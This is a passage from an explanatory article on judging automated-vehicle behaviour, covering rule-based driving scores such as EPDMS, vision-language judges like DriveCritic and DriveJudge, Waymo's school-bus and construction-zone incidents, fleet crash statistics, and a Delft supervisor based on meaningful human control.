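| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 92.7% | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The rule-based agent broke rules less often than the learned agent in ordinary scenes, but its violations in near-accidents were about twice as severe. This pattern is plausible because a planner that follows a given path has few ways to respond when somebody else makes a mistake. Both agents are far simpler than anything on public roads, so the comparison is weak evidence about rule-based and learned driving in general.

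The percentages also shouldn't be read as failure rates, because the software was searching for violations and counted a run if it broke even one rule. Nobody asked people to judge these runs, and many of the violations might not have bothered them. In one scene at a junction, an oncoming car turns left across the agent's path. In one run the agent fails to yield and hits the car, breaking three rules. In another it swerves, leaving its lane, the correct side of the road and the drivable area, which also breaks three rules. Almost anyone would prefer the second run, and it also comes out better under the ranking, although a simple count of violations would rate the two equally.

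### Scoring expert drivers

The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) is a widely used score for planned trajectories. It belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and usually covers four seconds of driving. As Song, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *DriveCritic*, it multiplies a set of penalties by a weighted average:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \Big(\prod_{m \in P} s_m\Big) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in A} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in A} w_m}$$

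Each sub-score $s_m$ runs from 0 to 1. The penalties $P$ cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The average $A$ covers time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two measures of comfort, each with a weight $w_m$ set in advance.

Lane keeping scores 0 if the car is more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress compares the distance the car covers with the distance a reference planner would cover:

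$$s_{\text{progress}} = \min\left(1, \frac{d_{\text{car}}}{d_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Suppose all five averaged sub-scores have equal weights and a van is blocking part of the lane. A driver who moves 0.6 metres out for three seconds and keeps going scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for everything else, so the total is 0.8. A driver who stays in the centre and covers only 60% of the reference distance scores $4.6/5 = 0.92$. The second driver scores higher, even if most people would have moved over.

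The Delft cyclist would be no better as a test case. A car that stays behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, and it gets full marks for progress if the reference planner also stays behind. A car that overtakes loses its lane-keeping mark and risks the penalty for driving in the wrong direction, which can reduce its total score to zero.

Song and colleagues checked the score against the trained drivers who recorded the data. If the score matched good driving, these drivers should score close to 1. They averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. Their sub-scores for collisions, direction, drivable area and time to collision were all about 1.00, but on the test scenes they scored only 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping. Lane keeping is scored as pass or fail, so the drivers failed it in about one test scene in eight.

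Drivers may have deserved to lose part of the missing 0.10, because even trained drivers make mistakes. NAVSIM also concentrates on challenging scenes, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary driving. To test whether the low scores were fair, Song and colleagues took scenes where the human driver had scored badly on lane keeping or progress. They paired the driver's path with an alternative from a fixed library of trajectories, in random order.

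In 663 test pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other made clearly more progress. The annotator preferred the human path in 608 pairs, or 91.7%. In some of these the driver had left the lane to keep going, and in others the driver had stayed in it and gone more slowly. A fixed weighting of lane keeping against progress would have trouble reproducing both preferences, because the right choice depended on the scene.

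In the other 503 pairs, the human path made less progress and both paths scored perfectly on everything else. The annotator preferred the human path in 304 of these pairs (60.4%). EPDMS must score the path with more progress higher, so it could match the annotator's choice in only the remaining 199. Over all 1,166 pairs, it matched the annotator's choice 41.4% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

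That figure is so low because Song and colleagues searched for scenes where the score was likely to be wrong. The labels also have a serious weakness, because a single annotator, the paper's main author, judged every test pair. This person had more than five years of research experience, followed a written guideline and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous, but also knew what the study was meant to show. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed with the labels.

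Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to make the same choices from camera images, a map with both paths drawn on it, the car's current motion and the two disputed sub-scores. Its choices matched the annotator's on 76.0% of the pairs. Always choosing the human path would have matched on 78.2%, although the model's inputs did not identify which path was the human one. Swapping the order of the two paths changed the model's answer in about 18% of the pairs, even though the order should not affect the choice.

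General-purpose models did worse. GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, agreed with the annotator on 55.2% of all the pairs without added instructions. When Song and colleagues gave it instructions drawn from their guideline, it agreed on 82% of the progress-only pairs. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but they suggest that much of the gap arose because the model had not been given the annotator's standards. People can write down some of those standards, but whoever applies them also needs to see the scene.

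### Switching rules off by context

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept the rules but let a vision-language model decide which to apply. The researchers searched a public collection of more than 300,000 driving clips for segments where human driving scored badly on the EPDMS rules. Annotators then answered yes or no to whether the driving was reasonable in its context. This gave 10,732 labelled segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 two-second windows.

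The annotators judged 15.3% of these windows to be driving failures. In the other 84.7%, they considered the human driving reasonable even though it had scored badly on some rule. They approved of a driver who crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, but not of one who stayed in the oncoming lane too long or one who cut through it on a left turn. A rule that only recorded whether the car had crossed the line would score all three the same.

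DriveJudge shows the model the camera view, a map and the car's path, and asks whether each of seven rules is useful for judging this scene. The model does not judge the driving itself. Ordinary code measures the violations, and the score becomes

$$S = \prod_{m \in P} \big(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\big) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in A} g_m w_m}$$

where $g_m$ is 1 if the rule is on and 0 if it is off. A penalty that is off becomes a factor of 1, and an averaged rule that is off drops out of the average. For the driver who moved out around the van, switching off lane keeping raises the score from 0.8 to 1.

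Sun and colleagues measured how well each score separates good driving from bad using the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 50 is chance. On 1,083 test windows, EPDMS scored 57.7 and DriveJudge 78.9. The fixed rules of EPDMS were therefore only slightly better than guessing on these difficult cases, and DriveJudge still ranked about one in five pairs the wrong way round.

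The improvement looks smaller when measured by simple accuracy. Since 76.7% of the test windows were reasonable, answering "reasonable" every time would be right that often. DriveJudge was right 84.0% of the time. GPT-5.4, which Sun and colleagues asked to score the driving directly, did no better than the constant answer, with an accuracy of 76.7% and an AUC of 48.6.

The rules still contributed a lot. Sun and colleagues also trained a model to score the driving directly, without the rules, and its AUC was 68.7, compared with 78.0 for a DriveJudge model of similar size. Vision-language models are poor at judging exact distances, which the code for the rules can measure, but that code cannot recognise that a truck has stopped to unload.

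Wrongly switching off a rule could excuse a dangerous manoeuvre. In the training data, Sun and colleagues marked a rule as irrelevant whenever annotators approved of driving that scored low on it. They did this even for the collision rule, although the model is instructed that collisions should always matter. Switching rules off also cannot help when people object to something that no rule measures. Even with the switches set from the annotators' own verdicts, the resulting scores matched only 93.8% of those verdicts.

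Context mattered less when Sun and colleagues used the two scores to compare planners. DriveJudge scored all eight planners higher than EPDMS did, but ranked them in almost the same order, with only third and fourth place swapped. EPDMS may therefore be good enough for comparing planners on average, but still be unreliable for assessing a particular manoeuvre. Training a car to maximise EPDMS would be more worrying, because the car would learn to avoid the small deviations that people consider sensible.

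### Why there is no overall rate

Song and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both selected cases in which human driving scored badly under fixed rules. The 85% and 59% figures apply only to such cases, not to the far larger amount of driving that no rule flags, so they do not measure how often fixed rules are wrong overall.

If a score flagged 4% of ordinary driving as bad and people found 85% of those cases reasonable, it would wrongly flag 3.4% of all driving. If it flagged 20%, the figure would be 17%. The overall rate of disagreement would also include bad driving that scores well, such as passing a cyclist in a way that frightens the rider but breaks no threshold. A dataset built from low-scoring driving will mostly miss such cases. To measure the overall rate, researchers would need to ask people about a random sample of driving.

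The 19% disagreement in the Reasonable Crowd test does not give that rate either, because it is a share of trajectory pairs in 92 chosen scenes. Some of those trajectories may be ones no competent planner would consider.

Cleaning the data can also change the result. Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs after removing 304 of the 1,166 as too ambiguous. It seems that they removed every progress-only pair in which the annotator had preferred the slower, more cautious human path, since there were exactly 304 of these. Consistent with this, a measure that always picks the human path was right in 70.53% (608) of the remaining 862 pairs.

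Some of the removed pairs were close, such as a car creeping forward compared with one standing still. But if the numbers are a good guide to which pairs were removed, the filtered test can no longer show whether a score gives progress too much weight. EPDMS agreed with 56.5% of the filtered labels, up from 41.4% before filtering, with no change to its formula. DriveJudge agreed with 82.8% and the DriveCritic model with 76.3%.

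### What people want from machines

The annotators for DriveJudge judged human driving, so their answers don't show whether someone who approves of a human driver crossing a double yellow line would let a robotaxi do the same.

The Delft interviews come closer, because the experts discussed an automated car behind a cyclist. Suryana and colleagues also told them that no safe passing zone was visible, then asked what would happen next and why. Some experts said what the car should do, although the researchers had not asked them that.

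Experts' predictions of what the car would do differed from their views on what it should do. Those who predicted that it would follow the cyclist mostly said that its software had to obey the law, or that following was safer. Only one expert, a specialist in automated vehicle law, said explicitly that the car should follow. Several others said it should overtake. They argued that a long delay would frustrate the drivers behind, being followed would make the cyclist uncomfortable, and disrupted traffic brings its own risks. One said that waiting behind the cyclist with the other lane empty would look "stupid" to human drivers.

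Five experts expected the person in the car to take over and pass the cyclist. In a car with a driver's seat, that person can break the law to pass, so the software doesn't have to. For a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the developer has to decide whether the software should break the law.

Suryana and colleagues also asked the experts to rank three interests. One declined, on the grounds that law and safety should settle the matter. The other 17 answered as follows:

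| Interest | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cyclist, who wants a safe buffer | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| The policymaker, who drew the line for public safety | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| The passenger, who wants to arrive on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

None of the experts ranked the cyclist last, so the last column also shows how they ranked the other two interests against each other. Ten put the policymaker's line above the passenger's punctuality, and seven did the reverse. Most therefore would not have broken the law just to get the passenger to a meeting. The case for overtaking rested more on the cyclist and the other drivers. Suryana and colleagues therefore propose that a car should obey the law by default and depart from it only when doing so is safe and benefits people other than its occupants. A planner with a single weight on delay can't distinguish delay to the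 occupants from delay to other people.

The experts came mainly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain, and one warned that expectations differ even among these countries. Dutch cyclists usually keep going unless a pedestrian clearly commits to stepping into the road, which might seem improper in California. An automated vehicle trained or tuned in one place could offend people in another without breaking the law in either.

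The wider public's views are much less clear. The British respondents who opposed speeding at a passenger's request seem to agree with the experts that convenience alone does not justify an exception, but the consultation about a self-driving bus was inconclusive on rule-breaking.

Neither result shows whether people hold machines to a stricter standard than human drivers. To find out, researchers could show people the same illegal pass of a slow cyclist, telling half that a person was driving and half that software was. The recall of Tesla's rolling-stop feature suggests a regulator may be stricter with software, but it is not evidence of what the public wants.

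## What has gone wrong on public roads

Hardly anyone wants an automated vehicle to use discretion around a stopped school bus. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. Yet in autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

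### Passing school buses

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an early case in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo with no safety operator on board came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the bus's left side. A careful driver would have waited in the side street until the lights went off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

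Austin's school district counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and November 20, or about 1.5 a week. Its letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented cases, although Waymo operates there too. The difference may partly reflect how closely each district monitors passing cars, because some Austin buses carry cameras that film them.

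Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that stop a car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

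Perception seems to have worked in these cases, since the cars had already begun to yield. The prediction was wrong, because a bus loading children isn't waiting for a car to move. The decision was also wrong, because even if a city bus had been stuck behind the Waymo, a careful driver would have kept it waiting until the school bus turned off its signals. After Waymo's fix, the software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

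The faulty priority probably existed before the violations began. Waymo told NHTSA that the features had been in the software before, and that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Until then, the software had presumably seldom predicted that a waiting car was blocking a bus, so the priority rarely affected what the car did. Engineers can test a priority thoroughly and still miss that it is wrong, because their tests cover only the conflicts that the rest of the software produces at the time.

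This case supports strict rules for some situations. A hard constraint against moving while a school bus shows its signals would have kept the car stopped, regardless of its predictions about other vehicles. Waymo has not said whether the features are hand-written or learned, so the case shows that badly ordered priorities are dangerous in either kind of software.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the new software on all its cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025. In a letter of November 5, it told the Austin school district that updates were in place, but the district counted five violations after that. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that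 the company considered its fixes sufficient. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update, so it changed nothing on the road.

More violations followed on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. These violations happened too late for an unfinished rollout to be the cause.

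The last of these is the best documented, thanks to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on a wide, undivided road. The software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

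The car's first decision was right, but it was reversed on bad advice from a remote assistant. The software evidently could not determine with confidence whether the bus's signals were active, which suggests some weakness in perception, but the assistant made the decisive mistake. The design was also at fault, because one wrong answer from someone who was not at the scene was enough to let the car proceed. Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Phil Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

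On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article gives 19 violations for Austin, the same number as the district's letter gave a year earlier. If those are the same 19, most of the later incidents must be additional ones.

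Nobody has published the reason for the later violations, but the January case suggests that the same visible behaviour can have several causes. Waymo had corrected the priority that made cars drive on, but a wrong answer from a remote assistant could still produce an identical violation. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. The company's later changes may therefore have worked, although that period includes the summer holidays.

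### A fallback in the wrong situation

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a much worse failure in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The designers had chosen to have the car pull over after a side impact. That makes sense after a scrape with another car, since a vehicle standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, but it is a terrible response when a person is under the car.

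The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. After this perception failure, the decision logic allowed the car to move despite uncertainty about what it had hit. A careful driver who had just seen someone fall in front of the car and felt an impact would have kept the car still and got out to look. After California suspended its permits for driverless operation, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would remain stationary in such cases.

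Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At two million miles a week, a fleet the size of Waymo's in late 2025 would cover 10 million miles in five weeks and 100 million in about a year.

### Waiting for permission in a blackout

Staying put can also be the wrong fallback. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stayed stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. A careful driver treats a dark signal as an all-way stop and proceeds in turn.

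Waymo's software contained that rule. The company reported a few days later that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before the car went ahead, a precaution from an earlier stage of the service. With lights out over such a wide area, the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

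A delay like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. If 10 remote workers each needed 30 seconds per request, they could answer 20 a minute. They would respond fairly soon if 15 cars a minute requested confirmation, but with 30 cars a minute the queue would grow by 10 every minute and reach 100 after 10 minutes. The next car would then wait 5 minutes in the middle of a junction.

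Waymo's software recognised the dark signals, so perception was not the main problem, and the traffic rule was the right one. The fault was that cars waited for confirmation regardless of how many others were waiting for the same thing. For one car on a normal day, asking for confirmation takes a few seconds and prevents an occasional mistake. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively.

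### Floods, closed lanes and police

The clearest failure of decision-making came in April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit reached floodwater too deep to drive through. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car "proceeded at reduced speed". Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but a driver who thinks the road ahead may be impassable should stop and turn around.

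The recall report describes the behaviour but not its cause. Waymo's interim remedy kept cars away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This is a blunt fixed rule, and some passengers miss a ride on days when the road is fine, but the company could apply it the same day without first fixing the software's decision-making.

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo says the vehicles did not recognise the signs, so this was a perception failure. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and entered lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway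 hazards", or both.

The wording does not specify how many of the seven cars made which mistake, and Waymo has not described the hazards. A planner could get the priority wrong if, for example, traffic ahead braked suddenly. If it considered only the objects it could detect in the next few seconds, it might rate an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place to go. A careful driver would brake behind the traffic instead, knowing that cones mean there may be workers further along. Swerving through the cones might still be right if the only alternative were a serious crash, so neither avoiding the traffic nor staying out of the coned-off lane should always take priority.

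Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the vehicle when it detects that it may be in one. Freeway rides began to return on June 25, but on November 5 three Waymos again drove into a construction zone.

The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the incident from a widely shared video. In a traffic break, officers typically weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, for instance while someone clears debris from the road. Human drivers understand from the flashing lights and the weaving that they should stay back.

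The causes of the two November incidents are not public. In the traffic break, the software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police, or it may have recognised them but treated them as slow vehicles with an open road ahead. Most planners favour overtaking slow vehicles, so they need an extra rule or a lot of training data to account for patrol cars that are driving slowly on purpose. Austin's police have reported related difficulties with how Waymos respond to officers' hand signals.

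California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. It said the recent construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

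### How often the fleets crash

The same company has a remarkably good crash record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%, and it varies by type:

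| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Hitting a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Outside researchers have also found large reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. That figure includes crashes without injuries, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's larger figures.

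Jang studied whether automated vehicles have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. The data covered every company that files federal crash reports, although most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was hit about eight times as often as it hit someone else. This helps explain why rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement in the table, since careful driving does less to prevent a crash that someone else causes.

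Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap in how often automated and human crashes injure someone. However, empty seats cannot explain the drop in injured pedestrians and cyclists, and the overall improvement is too large to dismiss.

### What a crash rate leaves out

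None of the school bus violations appears in these figures, because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, as police records do. If a Waymo passes a school bus, blocks a junction or drives past a police patrol without contact, the incident isn't counted. A crash between two other drivers trying to avoid a Waymo isn't counted either. The human figures also exclude freeways, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about the driving that California banned.

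One could argue that violations without crashes hardly matter. If each illegal pass of a school bus had a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a child, the 19 passes in Austin would add up to about 0.0002 expected collisions, compared with 55 serious crashes that Waymo's fleet has avoided. The assumed chance may be too high, since Waymo notes that its cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed.

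But besides lowering the average risk, the law on school buses lets a child cross without having to judge whether each driver will stop. A car that passes the bus doesn't give children that assurance, even if it is very good at avoiding them. The child and the parents also bear the risk without gaining anything from it, while the passenger, if there is one, arrives a few seconds earlier. An average over millions of miles in five cities can't settle a complaint like that. Road workers have a similar claim that cars should stay out of a closed lane.

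Restricting the cars can also lead to more injuries. In Austin, Waymo's cars had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If Waymo had accepted the district's demand to stop for about eight hours a day, every million miles that shifted to average human drivers would have led to about 2.7 more injury crashes. Some passengers would have stayed at home or taken a bus, which reduces that number. A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off bus routes when children are travelling, might have protected the students while adding fewer crashes. The same calculation isn't possible for the freeway ban without a human benchmark for freeways.

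### One driver in thousands of cars

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Austin now records a little over 7,000 such violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before it began working with a bus camera company, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo's 19 violations are a tiny share of the yearly total.

The district objected partly because the violations continued. An official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a violation notice in the first half of the school year did not receive a second. Some of them may not have met another bus with a camera, but many probably learned from the fine. The 19 Waymos ran releases of the same software, so in a sense one driver committed the same offence 19 times in about three months.

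Counting by distance makes the behaviour look far rarer. Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty priority, all from a period of about seven weeks in which its cars drove some 14 million miles. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, or roughly 90 years of driving for an average American. Neither way of counting is fair. The useful figure would be how often a Waymo passed a stopped bus when it met one. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. Without that number, nobody outside the company can say whether the cars were better or worse than people at this task.

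Shared software can also cause many cars to make the same mistake at once. Suppose 700 cars pass a confusing lane closure that 1% of human drivers would misread. With human drivers, about seven cars enter the closed lane. If all 700 cars instead run the same software, and it misreads 1% of closures, no car goes wrong at most closures, but nearly all of them do at one in a hundred. The average number of errors is the same, but the worst closures have about a hundred times as many. Real cars behave less uniformly than this because each meets slightly different traffic, and human errors also cluster, as the five drivers who passed the Austin bus show. Still, seven Waymos entered closed lanes on a single day, which is what one would expect from a shared fault.

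The same property makes repairs fast, as with Tesla's rolling-stop recall. Waymo updated its whole fleet for school buses in 12 days, faster than any city could retrain 7,000 drivers. But a new fault can also spread quickly. The August 2025 release reached most of Waymo's fleet within about a month.

Companies can try a software release on a few cars first, which catches common faults more easily than rare ones. In October 2025 Waymo had about 2,000 cars, each driving about 1,000 miles a week. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, a trial with 100 cars would have taken 12 weeks on average to produce one citation, although the company's own monitoring could have found an uncited violation sooner. Replaying recorded school bus encounters in simulation would have been much quicker, if someone had thought to check whether a change in prediction could make a stopped car move.

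## Checking plans against the reasons of the people affected

A Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A person took part in the decision, but the car did not respond to the reason for the law. Meaningful human control is a philosophical standard that distinguishes human involvement in a decision from responsiveness to human reasons. Engineers at Delft University of Technology have turned half of this standard into software that runs during the drive and checks the vehicle's plans against the reasons of the people affected. They tested it in simulation on the case of the slow cyclist and the double line.

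### What it means to track a reason

The standard comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and several governments wanted people to remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observe that policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed account of what this required. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the means to influence what matters, as when an operator pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

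They set two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, any outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. The Delft software deals only with tracking.

Tracking concerns what a system would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car may likewise be right to stay behind a cyclist but do so only because of the road markings, not because of the danger of oncoming traffic. To find out, an engineer would have to vary the traffic and see whether the car's behaviour changed.

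The definition does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat this as a separate moral question and accept that a system could meet the standard while pursuing bad goals. Suryana (2026) explains in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* that the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later adapted the idea to automated vehicles. They sorted reasons into four levels: moral values such as protecting life, longer-term goals such as the choice of route, manoeuvres such as overtaking, and immediate actions such as braking.

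Philosophers also disagree about what kind of reason a system should track. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that it must track normative reasons, which are considerations that really count for or against an action, and that tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic. A passenger's impatience, for example, may explain why they want to overtake without justifying the manoeuvre. This distinction matters for the Delft software, which tries to measure impatience.

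### Three people's reasons as formulas

The software considers three people. The policymaker wants vehicles to obey the line, the driver wants to arrive quickly, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. Each gets a score between 0 and 1 at every moment. With the values that Suryana and colleagues used in their supervision paper, the first two scores are

$$R_{\text{policymaker}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y > 0 \\ e^{0.2\,y} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

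$$R_{\text{driver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{12} < 10 \text{ or } d > 12 \\ e^{-0.2\,(t_{12}-10)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the car's distance in metres from the centre line (negative in the oncoming lane), $d$ is the distance between the car and the cyclist, and $t_{12}$ is the total number of seconds the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist.

The cyclist's score is the product of a term for distance and a term for being followed:

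$$R_{\text{distance}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d > 8 \\ e^{-0.2\,(8-d)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$R_{\text{following}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_8 < 5 \text{ or } d > 8 \\ e^{-0.2\,(t_8-5)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t_8$ is the time spent within 8 metres. Each term stays at 1 until the car passes a limit, then falls by about 18% for every further metre or second. Suryana and colleagues based the limits on studies of cyclists and drivers. The rate of 0.2 is an adjustable setting.

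The distance term above comes from the later paper on scoring trajectories. The supervision paper prints it with the sign reversed, so a car one metre too close would score 1.22 on a scale that ends at 1, and a closer car would score even higher. This is probably a misprint, because the simulated scores fell when the car came close. Suryana reprints the reversed version in one chapter of the dissertation and the correct one in the next.

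### A supervisor that triggers a new plan

The first Delft system is a supervisor that runs alongside an ordinary planner. The planner normally gives the traffic-rule term in its cost function a large weight, which keeps the car out of the oncoming lane. At each time step, the supervisor calculates the three scores and triggers a new plan if any of them is below 0.7. For the new plan, the planner can temporarily lower the penalty for entering prohibited areas.

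In the simulation, the car without the supervisor stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. By then the driver's score had fallen to zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner found a path through the oncoming lane, and the car passed the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. All three scores then returned to 1.

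This addresses one weakness of short-horizon planning with fixed weights. The supervisor tracks the total waiting time, so a delay too long to fit within any single plan can eventually change what the car does.

On this road, however, the supervisor works much like a timer. According to the formula, the driver's score falls to 0.7 once the car has spent 11.8 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. A designer could have written a similar condition into a rule-based system, reducing the penalty for crossing the line after about 12 seconds of close following. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 brings the trigger forward to 10.5 seconds, and lowering it to 0.5 delays the trigger to 13.5 seconds. The calculation would be the same even if the cyclist were about to turn off or the line were about to end.

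As printed, the timer also never resets, but pauses when the gap widens and resumes when it narrows. A car that had waited 12 seconds behind one cyclist would trigger a new plan as soon as it came within 12 metres of the next one.

The response to a low score is just as crude. Lowering the penalty for entering the oncoming lane makes sense when the driver's score is low, but it would be wrong if the policymaker's score were low because the car was already too far over the line. The policymaker's score would rarely fall below the threshold for that reason anyway. If $y$ refers to the middle of the car, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.705, which is just above the threshold. Based on the policymaker's score alone, the supervisor would let it stay there indefinitely.

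The cyclist's alarm has the opposite problem, because it goes off whenever the car is within 6.2 metres, and a car cannot stay that far away while passing on a road 7 metres wide. The supervisor therefore prompts the car to overtake and is triggered again while the car is overtaking. Suryana and colleagues do not explain how the planner should handle this, but the dissertation calls for a careful analysis of whether the controller remains stable when the supervisor intervenes repeatedly.

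### Ranking the new trajectories

The supervisor can trigger a new plan but cannot choose between alternatives, so Suryana and colleagues added a second system that ranks them. Each trajectory $\tau$ gets the score

$$S(\tau) = B(w) \sum_i w_i F_i(\tau)$$

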